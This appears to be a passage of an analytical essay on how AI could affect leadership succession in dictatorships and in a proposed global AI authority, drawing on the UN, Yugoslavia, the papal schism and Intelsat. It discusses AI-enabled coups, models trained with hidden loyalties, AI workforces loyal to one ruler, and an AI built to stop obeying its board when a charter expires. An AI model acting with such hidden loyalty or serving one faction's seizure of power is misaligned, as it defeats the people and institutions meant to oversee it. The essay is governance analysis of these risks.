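An AI selector could take account of who would fight, which a lottery cannot. In the earlier example, each of the five senior figures expects to keep 8 a year under a colleague, and the winner of a fight gets 25. Suppose one of them commands the troops in the capital and has a 40% chance of winning a fight, while the other four have 15% each. If a lottery gives power to one of those four, the commander fights, because he expects 10 from fighting and only 8 from accepting the result. If the commander gets power, the others accept him, because none of them can expect more than 3.75 from fighting.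 A lottery among the five would therefore start a fight four times out of five, while a selector that judged their strength correctly would avoid one by choosing the commander.

The drawback is that military strength, rather than the founder's directive, then determines who rules. The candidates would also have a strong incentive to exaggerate their strength. Officials in dictatorships already distort statistics in a similar way. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes how local officials suppress alerts when their superiors demand stability and inflate threats when they demand vigilance. Generals who knew that an AI was assessing their loyal battalions would probably include some that were disloyal and understrength.

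An AI could also judge candidates on ability, which is impossible when succession is decided by birth or lottery. But a losing candidate could dispute the judgement by claiming that somebody trained the AI to find him less fit to rule. A lottery result is harder to dispute because his followers can see that he lost by bad luck.

He might well be right. Rival factions could agree on a model in advance and record a digital fingerprint of its files, so that anyone could later confirm it had not been swapped. The fingerprint would not show whom the model had learned to favour, and Forethought warns that hidden loyalties could be very hard to detect, especially where the developers are well ahead of the inspectors. Very few people in a ruling elite could check for such loyalties themselves, so they would have to trust experts, and each faction would bring its own.

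China's experience with automated judgements would not reassure the people who decide successions. During the Covid pandemic, a green, yellow or red code on people's phones determined whether they could travel. In 2022, after a banking scandal in Henan province, local officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to keep them from travelling to a protest. Anastasopoulos and Lian also cite research on "algorithm aversion" suggesting that people become less willing to defer to an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. An AI selector would also have almost no record of success, because a regime needs a new ruler perhaps once in 16 years.

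A better arrangement might use AI to narrow the list of candidates and a lottery to choose the successor. Each faction's own AI would strike out any candidate the faction would go to war to stop, and someone would draw one of the remaining names in public. This would work only if no faction struck out every candidate but its own, which a strong faction would be tempted to do.

In some cases a selector would need very little intelligence. If no contender is much stronger than the rest and all of them mainly want to avoid a war, any public signal that everybody expects everybody else to follow would work, even a coin toss. An AI would then be useful mainly because the elite had agreed to follow its choice. That agreement would be as fragile as Togo's constitution if one of them commanded an army and preferred to take power by force.

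### Replacing the people who enforce the choice

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how a leader could stop needing such agreement by giving the work of soldiers and civil servants to AI systems loyal to him alone. In one scenario, a popular president orders the use of AI throughout the executive branch, has it prioritize his directives, and allows only minimal checks on whether his orders are legal. Officials resign and the press protests, but the courts, under pressure, let him go ahead.

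Such a workforce would probably be attractive because it could be large, cheap and always on duty. Forethought estimates that if AI becomes as efficient as the human brain by 2030, companies could run millions or billions of copies, each working around the clock. It also cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production. Today's robots cannot do a guard's job, but if they could, a palace guard of 5,000 robots on permanent duty would cost about $790 million a year at the current rate and less than $44 million at the lower one.

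Until that happens, Lian's point about human enforcers still holds, and Iran is a good example. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that Iran had installed AI-driven cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but that these could not keep millions of people off the streets in January 2026. The regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign Shia militias, and may have killed more than 30,000 people. Better cameras would not have saved it if the men with the guns had refused to shoot.

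Anastasopoulos and Lian also argue that AI cannot reliably identify whom a ruler should fear. A system that predicts disloyalty needs a threshold for calling somebody risky, and lowering it to miss fewer plotters means flagging more innocent people. They call this tradeoff the "autocrat's calibration dilemma", and it is worst when plotters are rare. In their example, a system that is 99% accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It finds nearly all ten but also flags about 10,000 innocent people.

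Their conclusion that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic is too strong. As accuracy improves, false alarms fall in proportion to the error rate, and the number of people a regime needs to watch matters as much. A ruler worried about his succession cares mainly about the few people who could take power. The table applies the same arithmetic to an elite of 1,000 people that includes ten plotters.

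| People watched | Accuracy | Plotters found | Innocent people flagged | Share of those flagged who are plotters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 99% | about 10 | about 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99% | about 10 | about 100 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 99% | about 10 | about 10 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 99.99% | about 10 | 0.1 on average | 99% |

The calibration dilemma is therefore much milder for succession than for control of the whole population, but the errors are more dangerous. A shopkeeper wrongly put on a list of suspects can do little about it, whereas an innocent general who learns he is on the list has troops and a good reason to act before the police arrive. Crown princes have struck for a similar reason, because they feared dismissal.

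Two of their other arguments apply fully to elites. People who know what the system looks for learn to avoid it, and ministers have better ways of doing so than ordinary citizens. A system that learns from past cases would also have few successions to learn from, since most regimes have had one or two, if any. Officials who were loyal for decades may behave quite differently in the week after the ruler dies, and even a system that detected present intentions perfectly would miss those they had not yet formed.

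The writers largely agree about present AI. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that every risk it describes depends on AI much more capable than what then existed, and that replacing people would take time. Lian is writing about regimes that still have human henchmen, as all regimes do. The writers disagree about future AI. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that even much better models will not solve the calibration problem, but they are talking about predicting what people will do. A ruler whose soldiers are machines would have to know that the machines are loyal, rather than predict which soldiers will betray him, and that problem might be solvable. Citizens would still be unpredictable, but they rarely decide who succeeds a dictator.

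Forethought has the better argument about succession in the long run, if a ruler can verify what his machines will do. Until machines can replace armed men, Lian's account describes every existing regime.

Even before AI can enforce a succession, the belief that it can may deter challengers. Anastasopoulos and Lian observe that citizens censor themselves because they might be under surveillance, whether or not anybody is watching. A ruler could similarly tell his generals that AI will enforce his choice of successor. If they all believe him, none will fight, and the claim will look true. But the first general to test it would find out how much AI could actually do, and the ruler's death is the natural time to try.

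### The engineers

Someone has to build and repair the machines. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, summarises an argument he made with the security expert Bruce Schneier. Dictators have usually preferred loyal mediocrities to able subordinates, because the able ones are the most dangerous, and have governed badly as a result. AI might end this trade-off, either by watching subordinates more closely or by replacing them. But the ruler would then depend on a few engineers whose work he cannot judge. Gunitsky and Schneier call them "digital praetorians", after the guards who installed and removed Roman emperors. The engineers could side with a challenger without attacking the ruler, simply by delaying warnings for a few hours.

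Imperial China shows how hard it is for a ruler to do without such people. In 1380 the first Ming emperor executed his chancellor for treason and permanently abolished the post, so that no minister could stand between the emperor and his officials. Later emperors could not read all the paperwork, and grand secretaries and palace eunuchs took over much of the chancellor's work. Niu (2026), who uses China as a model, calls the modern version "chancellorization". When AI prepares a ruler's decisions, it can make failures less visible without making them less likely, and real power moves away from the person who formally holds it.

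Regimes already treat engineers as indispensable. Gunitsky notes that when computer specialists began to leave Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, the government offered them deferments from conscription and cheaper mortgages.

Most autocracies would depend on foreigners as well, because they cannot build the best AI themselves. Two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, will run the giant data centre that is the United Arab Emirates' main AI project. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Anthropic switched the models off for everyone until the controls ended on 30 June. A regime that relied on those models would have had to manage any succession during the shutdown without them.

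### How far automation has gone

The best-known case of AI in a government post is Albania's. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI assistant on the state's public services website, as a minister that would rid public tenders of corruption. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so the legal power stayed with him. The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional. That December the authorities put the head of the state agency that had developed Diella under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. Albania is a democracy, and Diella has no role in choosing its leaders, but the case shows that giving an AI a minister's title changes little if people still run it.

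The prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced in 2026 that autonomous AI agents would take over half of the federal government's operations within two years. Russia's minister for digital development said in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials, or slightly more. The head of RT, a Russian state broadcaster, has said that some of its presenters are not real people, and was pleased that they need no salary and cannot be arrested. Such presenters also cannot stage a protest like Marina Ovsyannikova's in 2022, when she walked into a live Russian news broadcast with an anti-war sign. So far, these are promises and small-scale uses, and most of the work involved is clerical.

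Automating force has mainly helped people fight from further away. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade reported capturing Russian soldiers using only drones and ground robots. People steered the machines and could have refused to. The Insider's *AI in an iron grip* reports that Russia's Investigative Committee has identified hundreds of suspects by using AI to search terabytes of video, but officers still have to arrest them.

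A ruler who wanted to get rid of his digital praetorians would need AI that could also do the engineers' work. Gunitsky expects AI systems to need their engineers for the foreseeable future, though he mentions a prominent AI researcher who was convinced that the systems would soon run themselves.

The AI would have to be very reliable to replace the engineers. If a project consisted of ten tasks in a row and any failure ruined it, agents that succeeded at 50% of their tasks would finish about one project in 1,000, and agents that succeeded at 90% would finish about one in three. These figures exaggerate the difficulty because real teams try again when they fail, though this depends on somebody noticing the failure.

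### Replacing people who can still refuse

A regime that meant to automate its army would have to do so while people still ran it, and officers who expect to lose their posts have less reason to keep the peace at the next succession. Suppose the five senior figures, now equally strong, look ten years ahead. Each has a 20% chance of winning a fight, and winning is worth 250. If each expects to keep 8 a year throughout, accepting a colleague as ruler is worth 80. Fighting is then the better choice only for someone with more than a 32% chance of winning, so none of them fights. If they instead expect the new ruler to replace them with machines after three years, accepting him is worth only 24. Fighting is then better for anyone with more than about a 10% chance, so all five fight.

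A ruler who wanted to replace the people who decide successions could promise them generous pensions, but they would have to trust him to keep paying once he no longer needed them. He would do better to automate the troops around his own palace first, or to present automation as a defence against foreign enemies. Forethought expects competition between militaries to push them towards automation anyway, in which case generals might ask for it themselves.

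AI could also help a ruler control his officials until machines could replace them. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, argues that leaders can now combine records once held in separate systems to identify and punish large numbers of officials they consider disloyal. But the officials may prevent this. Gunitsky describes a Chinese system called Zero Trust, which compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to roll it back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored.

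## Which successions a global AI authority would face

Most of the evidence on succession comes from rulers who commanded armies and risked death if they lost power. The head of an international body is usually an official on a fixed term who commands no troops and can expect to retire safely. When UN secretary-general Dag Hammarskjöld died in a plane crash in September 1961, member states took more than six weeks to agree on a replacement, but no one used force to get the job.

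The record of dictators therefore applies only loosely to such a body. The crown-prince problem would be mild, because a deputy gains little by removing a chief who will leave in a few years. The coordination problem would take a different form, since governments that could not agree on a successor would probably leave the post empty. But a global AI authority would depend on its member governments, and some of these might be dictatorships with dangerous successions of their own.

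### What would have to be replaced

Two recent proposals show what such a body might look like. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to halt the development of AI much smarter than people. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for such a halt because it expects this kind of AI to cause human extinction. Under the treaty, the United States and China would form an Executive Council, and a technical body under a director-general would coordinate efforts to track AI chips and monitor data centres.

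In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), MacAskill proposes that governments build AGI together through a project with nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later. He offers the plan as a rough sketch and expects many of its details to be wrong.

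| | Scher and colleagues: a halt | Forethought: a joint project |
|---|---|---|
| Head | Director-general, whom the council appoints for four years, renewable once | No chief executive named |
| Governing council | The United States and China, who must both agree to any new member | Governors from countries with more than 1% of the investment |
| Staff | Technical divisions under the director-general | One or more AI companies under contract |
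| Member governments | Change by their own rules, and can leave with 12 months' notice | Change by their own rules, with 52% of the votes held by the United States |
| If members disagree | Nothing new is adopted | A simple majority decides most questions, and two-thirds of the votes the major ones |

The AI systems that the authority used would also need replacing, probably more often than any of the people.

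In a century, the council in the halt treaty would have to agree on a director-general about 25 times, counting reappointments, and the United States would hold 25 presidential elections. China abolished presidential term limits in 2018, so nobody can say when its next succession will come. If the nine founders of the joint project each changed leaders every five years on average, together they would change leaders 180 times in a century.

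Some of these handovers would go wrong. If the council had a 95% chance of agreeing on each director-general in time, it would have only a 28% chance of doing so 25 times in a row. An authority meant to last for generations must therefore be able to survive a deadlock.

### An empty chair

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would survive a deadlock fairly well at first. The council needs consensus for every new decision, so if the United States and China could not agree on the next director-general, the existing ban on large training runs would stay in force. Both countries' intelligence agencies would also continue their own checks on whether others were complying.

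A vacancy in the director-general's post would become a bigger problem over time. The article that creates the post provides for no acting head, and only the director-general can tighten the limits on training immediately in an emergency. Such a change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. They would restrict research to prevent this. If the restrictions failed and the limit stayed the same for four years, a legal training run could produce a model that would have needed 81 times as much computing at the start.

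The United Nations is close to having no secretary-general. António Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, and the Security Council has not agreed on a successor. To recommend a candidate, the council needs at least nine of its 15 votes and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States. The General Assembly then makes the appointment, and it has never rejected the council's choice.

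ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reported on 4 December that a tenth secret poll had failed. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led with 11 votes of encouragement, which would have been enough to win if two permanent members had not objected. Candidates now publish their plans and campaign finances and answer questions in public webcasts, according to the United Nations' *Selection and Appointment of the Next Secretary-General*, but a permanent member can still block them in secret.

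The UN Charter does not specify what happens if the Security Council cannot agree on a new secretary-general (Massoud, 2026, *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres's successor?*). Officials have discussed naming a caretaker or extending Guterres's term. A former UN official told The Straits Times that basic operations would continue without a secretary-general, but nobody could make senior appointments or handle the budget (*UN could soon be leaderless as race to succeed Guterres stalls*, 2026).

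The UN has resolved earlier deadlocks over the secretary-general with difficulty. In 1950 the Soviet Union vetoed a second term for the first secretary-general, Trygve Lie, and the General Assembly extended his term by three years on its own authority. The Soviet government then refused to deal with him, and he announced his resignation in 1952. The Assembly had filled the post but could not secure the Soviet cooperation Lie needed to do the job. In 1981 China kept vetoing Kurt Waldheim while the United States blocked his main rival, Salim Ahmed Salim. After six weeks the council settled on Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, because no permanent member objected to him strongly enough to veto him.

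AI could do much of the UN's routine work during a vacancy, but that work would probably continue anyway. It might be more useful as a confidential go-between. Each permanent member could tell the AI which candidates it would accept, and the AI could name anyone acceptable to all five. This would save months of polling, provided that such a candidate existed and that governments trusted the system and answered honestly.

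Agreement is easier when fewer countries hold a veto. Suppose each permanent member independently finds 60% of candidates acceptable. The chance that all five accept a given candidate is about 8%, and the chance that at least one of eight candidates satisfies them all is 48%. With only two vetoes, as in the halt treaty, that chance rises to 97%. But the two countries with vetoes would be the main rivals in AI, and each might reject a candidate because the other liked him.

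### Yugoslavia's rotating presidency

Tito, who led Yugoslavia from the Second World War until his death on 4 May 1980, tried to prevent a fight over his succession by having no single successor. Under the 1974 constitution, a collective presidency represented the country's six republics and two provinces, and its chair rotated every year in a fixed order. Lazar Koliševski of Macedonia took the chair the day Tito died, and it passed to a Bosnian eleven days later, on schedule.

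The rotation worked for eleven years. It solved the coordination problem because everyone knew who was next. It also made the crown-prince problem trivial, because the next chairman never had to wait more than a year and could hold the office for only one year.

The system failed once a faction controlled enough of the seats. By 1989 allies of the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević ran Montenegro and Serbia's two provinces, Vojvodina and Kosovo, which gave him influence over four of the eight seats. In March 1991 Serbia replaced Kosovo's member with the more obedient Sejdo Bajramović, a former army warrant officer. That May the chair was due to pass to Stjepan Mesić of Croatia, but Milošević's bloc denied him the majority he needed.

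Bajramović acted as head of state for six weeks. In that time, Croatia and Slovenia declared independence and the army began fighting in Slovenia. European governments pressed the presidency into seating Mesić at the end of June, but the army largely ignored him. The republics already disagreed about whether the federation should survive, so the deadlock did not cause the breakup by itself, but it left the country without a recognised commander-in-chief when the fighting began.

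An AI that interpreted the constitution would have changed little, because everybody knew it was Mesić's turn. An AI army that obeyed only a lawful majority of the presidency would have mattered more, because it could not have fought for Serbia on Milošević's orders alone. With the presidency split four to four, it would have had no orders, so Croatia and Slovenia could have left without a fight from the federal army, unless its standing instructions were to hold the country together by force. The outcome would have depended on what the drafters of the 1974 constitution had told the AI to do about secession.

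Milošević also gained control of most of his seats without breaking the rotation rule. An AI that checked only whether each new member had valid credentials might have approved them all.

### Two popes, then three

The papacy is a closer precedent than any dictatorship for a body with international authority and few soldiers. Its successions depended on the cardinals who elected the pope and on the kings whose subjects had to obey him, and in 1378 these two groups split.

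Pope Gregory XI had brought the papacy back to Rome after nearly seventy years in Avignon. When he died in March 1378, sixteen cardinals met while a crowd outside demanded a Roman pope, or at least an Italian one. They elected an Italian, Urban VI, who soon began to abuse them. That summer most of them left Rome, declared that they had voted out of fear, and elected Clement VII, who settled in Avignon. France backed Clement. England, which was at war with France, backed Urban, and Scotland, an enemy of England, backed Clement.

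The schism outlived both men because each side had an orderly succession. Each pope appointed his own cardinals, and they elected a successor when he died. In 1409 a council at Pisa deposed both popes and elected a third, but the first two refused to step down. The Council of Constance removed or accepted the resignation of all three claimants and elected Martin V in November 1417. For that election, six delegates from each of five "nations" joined the cardinals, and the winner needed two-thirds of the cardinals and of every national group. The council ended the schism by giving a share in the choice to the churchmen of the European rulers who had helped to create it.

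An AI record of the conclave could have established what the crowd shouted and how the cardinals voted, but it could not have settled how much fear makes an election invalid unless the Church had already agreed on a standard. Even then, the French king would have had good reason to prefer a pope in Avignon.

AI administration might have made the papal schism that began in 1378 easier to sustain. The rival popes had to compete for experienced clerks and tax collectors, but two claimants to a global AI authority could each run a complete copy of its administration, with the same records and skills. Each copy might sincerely regard its own side as legitimate.

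MacAskill's project has a safeguard that would help with this. Forethought proposes to encrypt the AI's files and divide them among the nine founders, so that six would have to agree before anyone could use them. This would prevent a schism, because two rival groups could not both have six of the nine members. But a five-to-four split would cause a deadlock, because neither group could unlock the files. The safeguard also works only while no group already has an unencrypted copy.

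### A world without outsiders

A truly global authority would have no foreign enemy to take advantage of a bad succession. Pizarro could exploit the war between the Inca brothers, and the Mamluks could attack after Hulagu withdrew most of his army, because they were outside the empires they fought. The authority's next leaders would also have no freer rival to learn from, which is why Caplan worried about world government. *Persistent Path-Dependence* adds that any worldwide institution, even a non-dictatorial one, might last longer because it would face no outside competition.

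Outsiders have helped to end some succession crises. European governments got Stjepan Mesić installed as head of Yugoslavia's collective presidency in 1991, although too late to hold the country together, and kings pressured rival popes to resign during the Western Schism. If a global authority split, every government able to mediate would already be a member with an interest in the result.

Members could also leave, and a handover would be a natural time to do it. A government that had accepted the authority under one director-general might distrust the next, and a new president might reject a treaty that an opponent had signed. Governments can abandon even a treaty with no end date, such as the one the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987 to ban a whole class of nuclear missiles. The United States left in 2019, accusing Russia of violations, and as Scher and colleagues note,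 Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer keep to the terms.

The proposed treaty includes measures to discourage countries from leaving. A country would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips before it left. If other countries later had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligent AI, they could sabotage or even bomb its facilities. These threats might restrain a small country, but they are much less convincing against the United States or China, both of which have nuclear weapons and half of the seats on the council.

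A stronger version would give each of the two countries a switch that could permanently shut down the other's AI chips. Each new president or party leader would inherit control of one. The threat might deter withdrawal, but it would also make every change of government in Washington or Beijing a security concern for the other country.

### Collective and captured authorities

The relevance of evidence from dictatorships depends on who controls the authority. An authority is collective if several independent governments choose its leaders and can refuse to reappoint them, and captured if a single person or faction fills the posts regardless of the treaty's terms.

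The UN, Yugoslavia before 1989 and the two proposals are collective, and the usual danger is that members deadlock or leave. A captured authority would be more like a personalist dictatorship. Its ruler would have no safe retirement and no fixed date for leaving, and his allies would have to wonder who would protect them after his death. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that highly personalist regimes were more likely than others to collapse when the leader died in office. The arguments about loyal AI armies, copied rulers and heirs with secret access to the AI would all apply to a captured authority.

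Capture could happen gradually, as it did in Yugoslavia, or through the strongest member. In MacAskill's plan, the United States could make most decisions alone, so anyone who controlled the American government could make them too. Major decisions, such as what aims to give the AI, need two-thirds of the votes, but the United States could pass that threshold by itself. It would hold 52% of the project, and companies could buy up to 23% but would have no votes. If companies bought the full 23% and only the remaining shares counted, the United States would have about 68% of the votes.

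Forethought's summary of the plan guards against this by also requiring the consent of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The draft treaty text mentions only the share of votes. This omission is worth fixing because the founders' consent might be the only thing preventing one government from controlling the AI. The plan also calls for limits on the AI's constitution to prevent it from being loyal to any single country or person, and for switches that would let every founder's leaders shut down the data centres.

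MacAskill and Hadshar defend this kind of shared control in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), arguing that if one government in a coalition becomes more authoritarian, the others can oppose it. If each of nine founding members independently had a one in ten chance of being under authoritarian rule at a given time, the chance of six or more being under it at once would be only about 1 in 16,000. The true risk is surely higher, because political movements spread across borders and a powerful member can put pressure on the rest.

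They would also restrict control to democracies. They cite a survey in which 64% of people across 24 countries thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. A coalition of those countries would probably have safer successions at home, but it would leave out China, which could then build a rival AI. Scher and colleagues instead include China to stop the race, even though this gives one of the two vetoes to a one-party state.

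Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty could help authoritarians, since it would centralise AI chips and monitor researchers. They think the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of the first superintelligent AI. They are probably right that two rival governments would be harder to capture than one company, but only as long as the governments remain rivals. If the leaders in Washington and Beijing found it convenient to keep each other in power, no other member could outvote them.

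### A charter with an end date

MacAskill and Hadshar would deliberately keep some succession points. They argue that if AI progress became fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a world government without anyone planning it, because its board would decide what the most powerful AI obeyed. Designing a good world government is very hard, and people might do it much better later with advanced AI's help. Forethought therefore recommends an explicitly temporary charter, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after a set number of years. In MacAskill's draft treaty, the members would have to make permanent arrangements within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

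An end date would also give members a chance to correct the distribution of power. MacAskill and Hadshar want fixed voting shares, because a country that could rapidly create digital citizens might otherwise take over by outgrowing the rest. They accept that fixed shares could become very unfair over time. The UN already has this problem. The five countries with vetoes got their seats as victors in 1945, and the Charter never requires them to give them up.

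Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) takes as its model the organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites. The United States and a small group of allies founded Intelsat in 1964 under interim agreements. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed the support of other members holding 12.5% of the votes. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so with their support the United States could pass such a decision after 60 days even if the Europeans opposed it.

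A similar rule could end some deadlocks in a global AI authority with many members. It would not work in a council of two countries, because lowering the requirement from two votes to one would let either country act alone.

The Intelsat members agreed at the start to negotiate permanent terms later. Talks began in 1969, and the definitive agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American share at 40% and took management away from COMSAT, the American company that had run the system. The United States, the strongest member, gave up its majority roughly on the agreed timetable, and the satellites kept working throughout.

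The United States accepted this bargain partly because it expected its technical lead to shrink. It cared more about controlling early decisions, such as which type of satellite to use, than later ones. Forethought warns that the same country might refuse such a deal over AGI if it expected its lead to grow. A promise to renegotiate means little if one member no longer needs the others by the time it falls due. Satellites also did not give any member the power to disarm the others.

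An obvious objection is that the authority is vulnerable at every renewal. Members know the date in advance and can prepare to leave, or threaten to leave to get better terms. Officials cannot be sure their jobs will survive, so they have reason to seek the favour of whichever government seems likely to win. The authority is then rather like an ageing ruler whose promises lapse when he dies.

The Church tried scheduled renewal after its schism. To prevent another, the Council of Constance decreed in 1417 that a general council should meet after five years, the next seven years later, and then one every ten years. The second of these opened at Basel in 1431 and soon quarrelled with the pope, Eugenius IV, over which of them was supreme. In 1439 the members who remained at Basel deposed him and elected a duke of Savoy in his place, which began a new schism that lasted ten years. Later popes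 let the schedule lapse.

More frequent renewals mean more such risks. If each renewal has a 5% chance of destroying the authority, renewing every ten years gives it a 40% chance of collapsing within a century. Renewing every 25 years cuts that to 19%, but members might then have to live with a serious mistake for that long. People who fear an AI catastrophe more than a permanent tyranny will therefore want fewer renewals.

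Much also depends on what happens to the old charter if the talks fail. If it stays in force until members agree on a new one, those who like the old terms can stall. If it lapses, the limits on dangerous AI lapse too, and members may start racing one another. A charter could instead keep its limits on AI in force until members replaced them, as in the halt treaty, but have voting shares and terms of office expire on a fixed date. A country that benefited from the old voting shares would then gain nothing by stalling, and a failed negotiation would not immediately free anyone to build dangerous AI.

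None of this would bind a captured authority, whose ruler could ignore the date or arrange a unanimous renewal. The members would need a means of enforcement that he did not control, such as MacAskill's shutdown switches. They could also train the authority's AI to stop taking orders from the board when the charter ran out, unless enough members had approved a new one. The AI would then guarantee a succession instead of preventing one, but only if the ruler had not already gained the power to retrain it.
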